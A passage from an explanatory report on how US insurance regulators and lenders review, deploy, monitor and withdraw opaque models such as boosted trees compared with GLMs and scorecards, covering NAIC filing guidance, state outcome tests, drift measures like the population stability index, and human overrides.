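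Whatever the procedure, the usual legal standard is that rates may not be inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory. Inadequate rates are too low to cover claims and expenses, and excessive ones are unreasonably high for the cover. Rates are unfairly discriminatory, in the traditional sense, if differences in customers' prices don't match differences in their expected costs. An insurer can charge 19-year-olds twice as much as 40-year-olds if they are expected to cost twice as much, unless the state bans the use of age.

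Accuracy counts for more in insurance law than in lending law because a model that predicts costs better can bring prices closer to the legal standard. A model that instead identified customers who would accept a price increase without shopping around might raise profits, but its accuracy would not justify charging them more. NAIC reviewers ask whether a model considers anything other than differences in losses.

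### Why generalised linear models became standard

Insurers used to set prices by looking at one variable at a time. Suppose drivers under 25 cost $1,000 a year and older drivers $500, whatever car they drive. Young people drive 60% of sports cars but 10% of other cars. The average sports car then costs $800 and the average other car $550, so an insurer that looked at cars alone would charge 45% more for a sports car. It would then add a surcharge for young drivers, so a young person in a sports car would pay twice for the same risk.

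A generalised linear model (GLM) avoids this by estimating the effects of all the variables together. In this example, it would find that sports cars cost no more than other cars once it had taken age into account. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for the outcome and a link function g, and the model estimates the expected outcome μ from

g(μ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

If the link function g is the logarithm, the effects multiply. With a base cost of $500, a factor of 2.0 for a driver under 25 and a factor of 0.9 for a car kept in a garage, the result is $500 × 2.0 × 0.9 = $900. The insurer can print these factors in its rating plan, and a clerk can check any premium with a calculator. The logistic regression behind a credit scorecard is also a generalized linear model (GLM), with a different link function.

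Most predictive models in US car and home insurance rating plans are generalized linear models (GLMs). In July 2026, Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries told regulators that actuaries often choose GLMs because they naturally resemble rating plans (minutes from NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2026). At the same meeting, Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society called GLMs' reputation for transparency overhyped. He said that once a GLM has more than about a dozen variables and 100,000 training records, people can see a coefficient but can't explain why it has that value.

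Still, a reviewer who sees a factor of 1.4 for renters can question it, as with an odd weight on a scorecard.

Insurers also use complex models alongside GLMs. Liu described companies that use AI to train a simpler model, which they then use day to day because it costs less to run. He thought this was probably not happening in ratemaking, since he had seen no filing in which an insurer asked a regulator to approve whatever values such a process produced. Outside ratemaking, he said, insurers already use AI-trained GLMs.

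An opaque model can also be part of a rating plan that looks readable. An insurer might use boosted trees to sort customers into 20 tiers and print one factor for each tier. Anyone could check the premium calculation, but not see why a customer was placed in tier 17. The NAIC therefore recommends that regulators review a model that supplies an input to the main model, such as a credit-based insurance score, the same way they review the main model.

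### Following a boosted-tree filing

Suppose the lender's insurance business covers 200,000 cars, 20,000 of them in one state, and wants to replace its GLM there with boosted trees. The NAIC wrote the appendix to its 2020 white paper for GLMs, then added NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) for boosted trees and random forests, which average many trees built on random samples of the data. Both appendices sort the information a reviewer might want into four levels:

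| Level | When a reviewer needs it | Examples for tree-based models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | How the insurer split its data; number and depth of trees; a plot and an explanation for each variable |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the most basic models | Steps taken against overfitting; stability over time; effects on existing customers' premiums |
| 3 | If concerns remain | Correlations between variables; whether small changes in a customer's details cause large changes in premium |
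| 4 | If serious concerns remain | Variables the insurer tried and dropped; access to the people who built the model |

The NAIC expects insurers to have more than half of this information in their files already. About a quarter should take little extra analysis, and the rest would take more.

The reviewer would first ask how the insurer divided its data and whether anyone looked at the validation data before training ended. If someone did, the insurer must explain why. The NAIC calls tree-based models "notorious for overfitting", so it also recommends comparing lift charts for the training and test data. To draw a lift chart, an analyst sorts policies by predicted cost, divides them into groups, and plots the predicted and actual averages for each group. If the lines match on the training data but not on the test data, the model has overfitted.

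This check is difficult in a single state. The checklist in NAIC (2025), a manual for the association's own model reviewers, calls for charts with at least 20 groups for both the state and the whole country. If the insurer held back one policy in five, it would have 4,000 test policies in the state, or 200 in each group. A group with a predicted claim rate of 5% should have 10 claims, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. Nationally, the same group would have 2,000 policies and usually between 81 and 119 claims. The national chart could therefore look convincing even if the state's regulator couldn't tell whether the model suited local drivers.

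The appendix also includes rules of thumb about the trees. If two models have similar errors, the one with fewer trees is preferable. A maximum depth of eight or more is extremely high, and learning rates, which control how much each new tree changes the estimate, are commonly 0.20 or less. A reviewer can check these settings without reading any trees, but they mainly help detect overfitting and show little about what the model has learned.

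The insurer supplies two kinds of plot. An importance plot ranks the variables by how much they contribute to the predictions, and the 2025 checklist calls for an explanation of why the less important ones are still in the model. An effect plot shows how predicted cost changes as one variable changes, and the reviewer should get at least one for every variable.

The simplest kind of plot, a partial dependence plot, averages the individual plots that a bank's validator might draw, so it also uses predictions for impossible people, such as 18-year-olds with 30 years of driving experience. An accumulated local effects plot avoids most of these by making only small changes to each customer's real age. The NAIC accepts either of these plots or a Shapley plot.

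The insurer must also show that someone else could reproduce its prices. The 2022 appendix puts complete documentation at Level 1, as diagrams of every tree, equivalent if-then statements, or a table of every combination of customer characteristics. The table is only practical for small models, since 20 variables with five values each would need about 95 trillion rows. The 2025 checklist lists complete documentation as only "sometimes needed" and usually requires a diagram of the first tree in each model and worked prices for ten sample customers.

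That seems a sensible change, since several hundred diagrams would help an auditor check premiums but not judge the model's design.

### Prediction, causation and a plausible reason

The most disputed request is for a "rational explanation" of each variable's relationship to losses. In the NAIC's example, an insurer that used murder or theft statistics to predict wind damage would have to justify using them.

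Insurers have objected that regulators are asking for proof of causation, or for results that match the regulators' intuition, when the law only requires prices to reflect expected costs. The actuarial profession's standard on risk classification has long let actuaries use a characteristic without establishing that it causes losses. Intuition can also be wrong, and insurers would gain less from better models if they could use only the relationships that people already expected.

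The NAIC says an explanation should go beyond correlation, but "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". If the insurer has no rational explanation for a variable, the reviewer may look more closely. The NAIC's white paper doesn't tell the regulator to reject the variable, and it can't change the legal standard. It left the relative importance of causation and correlation for later guidance.

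This answers the legal objection reasonably well, but the requirement may be too easy to meet. If people who pay annually have fewer accidents, an insurer can say they are more careful, and if they have more, it can say they are richer and drive more. An explanation is better evidence if the insurer writes it down before seeing the plot, which the NAIC doesn't require.

An explanation can still be useful when an insurer has tried many variables. In the white paper's example, a company tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the variable had no real effect. If all 1,000 variables were useless, about one would reach 0.001 by chance, and the probability that at least one did would be 63% if the tests were independent. A variable chosen this way needs some other support, such as a good reason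 to expect it to matter.

The 2020 white paper put the explanation at Level 3 for GLMs, so a reviewer would ask for it only if other concerns remained. The 2022 appendix moved it to Level 1 for tree-based models. The 2025 checklists make a list of explanations essential for GLMs, tree-based models and penalised regression (where the NAIC places additive models). Insurers should therefore now supply explanations at the start, even for a readable model.

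The boosted trees could meet this requirement more easily than it might seem. If they used 20 familiar variables, the insurer would need 20 plots and 20 short explanations. But much of the trees' advantage may come from combinations of variables, which separate plots don't show. A model that used second-by-second data from a car's sensors would meet it less easily, because a single reading, like a single card payment, has no fixed meaning.

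### Who reviews the model

Many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own, so NAIC staff review models for states that ask. They write a technical report, but they don't recommend whether to accept a model or any of its variables. They also don't test for disparate impact or for correlation with characteristics that insurers may not use. A state that wants those tests has to run them itself.

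Under the 2025 manual, the staff mainly review models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from outside vendors operating in at least ten states, although they can make an exception for a new kind of model from a smaller company. Each state can normally request two initial reviews a month. The reports, which policyholders can't read, go into a database that other participating states can search, so a large insurer may face questions in one state that were first raised in another.

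The lender's insurance business is far too small to be in the top 20. Its boosted trees might qualify as an exception. If they don't, a state without specialist staff would have to review them on its own. The state could accept the model quickly or delay it for a long time, and neither outcome would be much evidence of whether the model was sound.

### Notices about credit reports

An insurer that uses credit reports must also decide which customers to notify. Federal law requires notice when a report leads to worse terms, but a new customer has no earlier price to compare with the quote. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a first quote can count as adverse if the customer would have paid less had the insurer not considered their credit. GEICO did not have to notify one applicant because a neutral credit score would have given him the same price.

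With a GLM, the insurer can pick a neutral credit factor, say 1.0, and notify everyone whose factor is higher. With boosted trees, the effect of a credit score depends on the rest of the file, so the insurer has to recalculate each price.

Whether a customer should get a notice can depend on how the insurer removes the effect of her credit score from her price. Suppose her quote from the trees is $1,000. If the insurer replaces her score with the average one, the quote falls to $980, and she should get a notice. But if it calculates her price with every other customer's score in turn and averages the results, it gets $1,040, because a few very low scores produce very high prices, and she gets no notice. The Court did not have to decide between such methods, so the insurer should choose one before it launches the model and apply it to everyone.

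### The model bulletin and the twelve-state pilot

Insurers also use models outside rate filings, to handle claims, detect fraud and choose customers. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, a template that states can issue to their insurers, and many have issued it. The bulletin restates that existing insurance laws apply to decisions made with AI. It also calls for insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, with controls matched to the risk of harm to consumers. It doesn't ban opaque models or set a minimum level of explainability.

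In March 2026, twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing a questionnaire about how insurers govern their AI in practice. Trade groups had heavily criticised it before the pilot, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The NAIC later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to clarify its purpose. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) notes that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers separately.

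The fifth draft appears in papers for the August 31 meeting of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). It has four parts:

- how many AI systems and models the insurer uses, and for what
- how it governs them
- details of its high-risk models, including their limitations and how the insurer tests them
- the data the models use, from driving behaviour to aerial photographs.

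The draft contains a new question about how the company ensures that models which recommend or make decisions are explainable, but it doesn't specify what answer would be good enough. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators also want to know whether a company can audit and explain an individual outcome.

Regulators and insurers disagreed about whether the questionnaire should cover GLMs, which states already review in rate filings. A Nevada regulator argued that GLMs are not AI because people specify their structure in advance. Sadkin thought the label made no difference to the customers affected. In the fifth draft, the NAIC treats GLMs as a machine learning technique that can also discriminate unfairly, but has insurers count them separately so that regulators can leave them out. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine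 Learning* reports that the NAIC broadened the pilot in September.

The pilot was due to run through September, followed by two more drafts and a planned adoption vote at the NAIC's fall meeting. The August papers list changes to the questionnaire but no findings about insurers' models. Until regulators publish such findings, the pilot shows what they want to know but not whether insurers can explain their models.

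### Models and data from vendors

Insurers often buy scores from companies that won't disclose how the scores work. The NAIC has drafted a framework under which vendors would register with regulators if they supply data or models for pricing or underwriting property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home cover. Alston Privacy explains that the registry is not meant to be a licensing system and that insurers would still have to check their vendors.

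The draft drew 11 comment letters, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). One complaint was that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control. This is fair, since a vendor may sell a sound score for home insurance that an insurer then misuses to price something else. Other commenters raised doubts about confidentiality, overlap with existing filings, whether registration would really be voluntary, and how large a model change would have to be before the vendor reported it. In August the drafting group hoped to have a revision ready for the fall meeting.

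The framework could help with secrecy, because a regulator might get information that an insurer can't. It would help less with complexity, and it wouldn't guarantee that the data about a particular customer were right. Liu gave the example of an insurer judging the condition of his roof from satellite images. He would want to know that it had looked at his roof and not his neighbour's, and to be able to contest the result. A readable model wouldn't protect him from the insurer using an image of the wrong roof either.

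### Testing outcomes in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data, and of algorithms and models that rely on such data, if the result is unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability or certain other characteristics. A worse outcome for one group violates the law only if it exceeds what the group's expected losses and other legitimate insurance considerations can reasonably justify.

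The state first wrote governance rules for life insurers, which took effect in 2023, and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. A draft rule from September 2023 would test outcomes by requiring life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums by race. If an insurer approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the gap would exceed the draft's threshold of five percentage points. If the gap was also statistically significant, the insurer would have to test which variables contributed to it.

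New York's financial regulator combined both approaches in a circular letter in July 2024. It expects insurers to show that the variables they use have a rational as well as a statistical connection to the risk. They should also check their models for disparate impact, using a test much like the effects test that Regulation B used to apply to lenders. An insurer can't cite a vendor's trade secrets to justify giving a customer vague reasons.

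Outcome tests work equally well on GLMs and boosted trees, because they require only the model's decisions. They can reveal a harmful proxy that has a plausible explanation. But they can miss errors that affect all groups equally, and estimates of race from names and addresses are often wrong for individuals. The results also depend on which groups the regulator tells insurers to compare.

### The international and European positions

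In its July 2025 paper on supervising AI, the IAIS expects more explanation where a model could do more harm. It also lets insurers limit a complex model to challenging a simpler one. The lender's insurance business could keep its GLM for pricing and, as Rudin recommends, use boosted trees to find what the GLM misses. If the trees showed that young drivers with high mileage cost 30% more than the GLM predicted, the insurer could check this, add a factor for that combination to the GLM, and file it with an explanation.

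The insurer would then get some of the trees' benefit without using them to set anyone's price. With a few dozen familiar variables, it might lose little accuracy, as in the FICO challenge.

In August 2025, EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, issued an opinion covering AI uses outside the AI Act's high-risk list, such as car insurance pricing. EIOPA wants insurers to be able to explain outcomes in a way that suits the listener. If an insurer can't fully explain a model, it can compensate with other safeguards, including closer human oversight. EIOPA also expects insurers to watch for biased outcomes. This approach gives insurers more room to set prices directly with an opaque model than the IAIS's challenger arrangement does, but they have to persuade their supervisor that the safeguards are enough.

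### Which norm each body applies

| Rule or body | What a model needs |
|---|---|
| Traditional US rate standard | Prediction suffices, if prices follow expected costs and avoid banned variables |
| NAIC white paper, tree appendix and 2025 checklists | Prediction plus a plausible reason for each variable |
| NAIC bulletin and pilot questionnaire | Governance and testing in proportion to risk, with no fixed standard of explanation |
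| Colorado | Tests of outcomes |
| New York | Prediction plus a plausible reason, and tests of outcomes |
| IAIS | Prediction plus an explanation suited to the risk, or use only as a challenger |
| EIOPA | Prediction plus an explanation suited to the risk, or other safeguards, with monitoring of outcomes |

None of these bodies bans boosted trees outright. But an insurer that operates in several states can't rely on the most lenient standard unless it maintains different models in different states. The lender's insurance business would have to prepare the plots and explanations for one state and the tests of outcomes for another. It has only 200,000 cars to spread that cost over, so it would need considerably better predictions to justify replacing its GLM.

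## Setting limits, monitoring and withdrawing an opaque model

Suppose the invented lender's approvers accept the boosted trees for personal loans. Staff still can't interpret the model, so they should try it on a small share of applicants before using it for everyone, and they need to be able to stop using it quickly. They should also agree before launch which results would make the lender return to its scorecard, because afterward someone can usually find a reason to wait for another month's figures.

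### Deploying in stages

A cautious way to begin is shadow mode, in which a new model scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, reports that the payments company Adyen runs models this way. Some firms use a champion-challenger arrangement, in which they send a fraction of their cases to rivals of the current model. The lender could combine the two methods:

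| Stage | What the lender measures | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running for three months, with the scorecard still in charge | Whether live scores match the developers' scores for the same files; how often the two models disagree | An unexplained mismatch, or disagreement well above the 15% in the lender's test |
| Trees for a random 13% of a year's applications | Defaults among about 1,000 people whom the scorecard would have refused | 19 defaults by the time the loans are six months old, or 62 by 24 months |
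| Trees for half of applications | Defaults against predictions; refusals by group; successful appeals | More defaults than chance would explain, or a rise in refusals that staff can't account for |
| Trees for 95% of applications | The same, plus defaults among people whom only the scorecard would approve | The same, or signs that the scorecard would now do better |

Silent running costs little and can expose ordinary faults. If the live system supplied monthly income but the training data used annual income, the live scores would differ from the developers' scores for the same applicants. But silent running can't show whether the trees choose better borrowers, because the scorecard still refuses applicants whom only the trees would approve.

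The 13% stage gives loans to about 1,000 of those people, as in the trial of random approvals. The lender expects 4.8% of them to default, and the trees have no advantage if 8% do. A limit of 62 defaults at 24 months would stop about 99% of useless rollouts and only 3% of sound ones. A check at six months would be much less reliable. If a quarter of defaults normally happen by then, the lender should expect 12 if the trees work and 20 if they have no advantage. A limit of 19 would stop 4% of sound rollouts but only 62% of useless ones.

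Waiting another 18 months for the full result would cost the lender about $1.9 million if the saving is real. Using the model for half of applications after the six-month check is a reasonable compromise.

Even at the last stage, the lender should keep using the scorecard for a random 5% of applications. Otherwise it would stop learning how well loans are repaid by people whom only the scorecard approves. This costs 5% of the expected saving, or $72,000 a year.

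### Forcing risk to rise with missed payments

A monotonic constraint makes the estimated risk move in only one direction as an input rises. The software can enforce this while it builds each tree. It rejects any split that would give people with more missed payments a lower risk, and limits the values in the branches below so that later splits can't reverse the order. If every tree meets the constraint, so does their sum. Staff still can't trace an estimate, but they know that an extra missed payment will never lower the estimated risk for an applicant whose file is otherwise the same.

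Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained versions of three popular boosting programs on five datasets. The last column gives the average percentage by which the constraints reduced the AUC:

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
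| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

For a model with an AUC of 0.75, a 0.2% loss is 0.0015 and a 2.4% loss is 0.018. Koklev concludes that constraints reduce performance most when the dataset is small and many inputs are constrained. The Polish result fits this, but five datasets are too few to separate the two causes. The constraints worsened the Polish models' probabilities more than their rankings. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, got 12.9% worse.

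The invented lender has plenty of data and familiar inputs, so constraints would probably reduce its model's accuracy only a little. If they raised its default rate from 4.60% to 4.62%, it would have 12 more defaults a year, costing $72,000. It might also have to move its 8% cut-off. *Constrained Machine Learning Models for Credit Default Prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) found that constraints pushed predicted risks on LendingClub loans towards the average. Predictions fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

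A constraint can block a false pattern without supplying the true one. Because the lender made reminder calls to borrowers who had defaulted before, the trees might have learned that a previous default lowers risk. With a constraint, the trees would probably ignore previous defaults, because nothing in the records shows that a previous default raises risk when nobody phones. The false pattern could also return through an unconstrained column, such as the number of calls staff made to the borrower.

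Constraints don't help much with applicants unlike anyone in the training data either, so the lender should send those people to a loan officer.

### The population stability index

Once the model is in use, the lender can check every month whether its applicants still resemble those in the development data. The usual measure in credit is the population stability index:

Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of applicants in a risk band, taken from the development data, and a is the actual share now.

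| Risk band | Expected | Actual | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. The lender does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25.

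If the default rates in the three bands are 2%, 6% and 15%, the shift in the table raises the average risk of the lender's applicants from 5.8% to 7.1%, yet by that standard the lender can ignore it.

The thresholds are also the same whatever the sample size. With k bands and n applicants, chance alone produces an index of roughly (k − 1)/n. For ten bands and 50 applicants, that is 0.18, which is above the lower threshold. For three bands and the 8,300 applications the lender gets in a month, it is about 0.0002, so an index of 0.063 is certainly not due to chance. Potgieter and colleagues propose a different statistic. The bank first decides how large a shift it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any band, and then adjusts the alarm for sample size. With a tolerance of five points, the ten-point shifts in the table would be a cause for concern.

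Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on data that had not changed. With a threshold of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 12 days with 150 records, and on none with 300. The lender could therefore use the index for all its monthly applications together but not for a branch with 50 customers. A detector must also catch real changes. Another method in Singh's comparison raised few false alarms but detected almost nothing when the simulated applicants were up to 20 years older.

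An alarm doesn't show what has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a new credit provider that runs a check on everybody for marketing. Every file then has one more credit enquiry, so a scorecard that counts enquiries rates people as riskier although nothing about them has changed.

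### Changes that only outcomes reveal

The index doesn't use outcomes, so it can't detect a change in P(y given x), the chance of default for people with the same file. If the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20% while everyone becomes twice as likely to default, the index is zero.

Solozobov demonstrated this with four monitors and 1.37 million LendingClub loans. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of a year's loans, without altering the loan files, could not change any monitor's reading and did not, because all four use only the files and the model's output. Yet from 2011 onwards, without any artificial change, the same monitors gave their most serious alert every year because borrowers no longer resembled those of 2008, when the model's training data ended.

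Newer methods try to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones before outcomes are known. The method in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm based on disagreement between models. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), by Tan, Shih and Yang of American Express, adapts statistical process control, a method for spotting unusual variation. These methods may reduce false alarms, but Solozobov's argument still applies to them. If the files look the same as before, any calculation based only on them will too. Another approach estimates accuracy from a model's own probabilities. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), such estimates are typically too optimistic when the relation between files and outcomes changes.

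The lender therefore has to wait for borrowers to miss payments, and this delay can make an outcome-based alarm useless. In one simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. The alarm went off soon after the decline began if outcomes were immediate, but never went off during the simulation if they took a year.

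The lender can shorten the wait by comparing loans at the same age. Suppose the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 4.6% to 5.6%. The lender makes 15,000 loans a quarter, so by the time they are all six months old it would expect about 210 defaults, compared with 173 without the rise. Without the rise, the number should stay below about 199, so the lender would usually notice the problem, but only nine months after it began.

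Monitoring should track predicted probabilities as well as AUC. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. No model's AUC fell, but the predicted probabilities no longer matched the actual default rates. Applying a single correction to all of a model's predictions removed 64% to 93% of the calibration error, but the correction relied on the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had in time. Part of the rise in defaults may be an artefact, because the dataset leaves out loans that had not finished.

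Shoeibi and colleagues suggest trying recalibration before retraining in such a case. A model trained on the 2016 loans had an AUC only 0.013 higher on average, so retraining would have added little. Their results also suggest that the invented lender's opaque model may lose some of its advantage over time. Boosted trees led logistic regression by 0.016 on the 2013 test loans but by only 0.006 on the 2016 loans. The 0.016 lead is uncertain, since each AUC from 2013 has a margin of error of almost 0.01.

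### Letting staff override the model

Loan officers could catch some of the model's mistakes long before defaults reveal them, but they may also make their own. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex ones.

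Overriding a model is a different task from replacing it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges deciding bail did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better than the algorithm. Most judges did no better than chance. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews similar evidence and concludes that people are generally bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

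Staff do better when they have information that isn't in the file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who screened calls about child abuse with the help of a risk score. They were less likely to follow the score when the system displayed it wrongly, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. In lending, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that sell to other firms on credit, in which a randomly chosen half could adjust a machine's recommended credit limits. Their customers' later credit risk fell, but only among private firms with no public accounts or social media. It rose where suppliers competed for the same customer, although those suppliers also won more orders.

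*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers interviewed each applicant for about 30 minutes and had the final say over a model's recommendation. It found that the officers increased profits on average. They raised profits more when they recorded facts such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit, and less when they came from the borrower's home town or were working at peak hours. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any good customers the officers turned away.

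The number of overrides also matters. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which the gains came from a small number of corrections, and excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Showing loan evaluators the model's main reasons made their overrides more selective. In the apartment-pricing experiments, by contrast, seeing a model's weights made people worse at catching its mistakes. The results may differ because the loan evaluators were looking for reasons that contradicted each other.

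The invented lender should let officers override the trees if they can name a relevant fact that isn't in the file. It should pool the results across officers, because one officer's record is too small to judge. If an officer approves 50 people whom the trees would refuse, and 8% are expected to default, anything from one to eight defaults could be chance. To judge the officers' refusals, the lender would also have to approve some of those applicants at random, because it can't see whether people repay loans they never received.

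### Returning to the scorecard

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite IAIS advice that if an AI system can't give enough confidence in new conditions, it should fail safely or pass cases to people. The lender can't pass every case to people, because it gets about 400 applications each working day, and reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 25 loan officers who did nothing else.

The fallback for an opaque credit model has to be another model, such as a scorecard. Staff must keep the scorecard's data feeds and reason codes working, recalibrate it as default rates change, and practise switching to it.

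Some problems don't require withdrawing the model completely. Federal Reserve guidance also mentions redevelopment and overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output. If pandemic relief changed the meaning of a clean payment record, for instance, the lender could add two percentage points to the estimated risk of everyone receiving relief while it investigated. Solozobov's graded responses range from more manual review, through a more conservative lending policy, to a complete rollback.

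If defaults rise, the scorecard might be doing just as badly, so the rise alone is not a reason to return to it. The 5% of applications still on the scorecard allow a direct comparison, but it is slow because in a year they would include only about 375 borrowers whom the trees would have refused, with seven or eight defaults among them after six months.

The lender will have to act on incomplete evidence, so it should work out what each kind of mistake costs. In a normal year, the trees save $1.44 million compared with the scorecard, or $120,000 a month. Suppose that in a shifted year 5.6% of the borrowers they approve default, against 5.3% with the scorecard. The 180 extra defaults then cost the lender $1.08 million, or $90,000 a month. If it considers only its own money, the lender should go back to the scorecard once it thinks the chance of a shift is above 57%, which is 120/(120 + 90).

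### How rare shifted years must be

The same figures show whether the trees are worth deploying at all. Suppose the added controls cost $0.5 million a year, and p is the share of years that are shifted. In millions of dollars, the average annual gain is

1.44(1 − p) − 1.08p − 0.5

This is zero when p = 0.94/2.52, or about 37%. If shifted years are more common than that, the lender should keep the scorecard.

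Faster withdrawal raises the figure, because the lender loses less in each shifted year:

| Return to the scorecard | Loss in a shifted year | Break-even share of shifted years |
|---|---|---|
| Not within the year | $1.08 million | 37% |
| After nine months | $0.81 million | 42% |
| After six months | $0.54 million | 47% |
| After three months | $0.27 million | 55% |
| Immediately | None | 65% |

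By watching early arrears, the lender could withdraw the model after about nine months, so the faster withdrawals in the lower rows require some other warning, such as a new law. A more sensitive alarm would also reduce savings by raising more false alarms. If these sent the lender back to the scorecard for half of one normal year in four, the average saving in a normal year would fall to $1.26 million, and the break-even share for a six-month withdrawal would drop from 47% to 42%.

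The lender won't know p precisely. If two of its last ten years were shifted, its best estimate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%, even if the years are independent. The loss in a shifted year could also be far larger than $1.08 million.

With the additive model as the alternative, the sum would start from a saving of only $360,000 a year.

Above all, the calculation leaves out harm to applicants. Including the harm that defaults do to borrowers would favour the trees in normal years, when they prevent 240 defaults, and count against them in shifted years.

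Wrongful refusals are harder to include. Suppose a fault in the trees led the lender to refuse 2,000 self-employed people who would have repaid, and to lend to 2,000 equally reliable people instead. Neither its profits nor any measure based on defaults would change. The lender could detect the fault only through refusal rates by group, appeals or random approvals, and it would have no financial reason to look.
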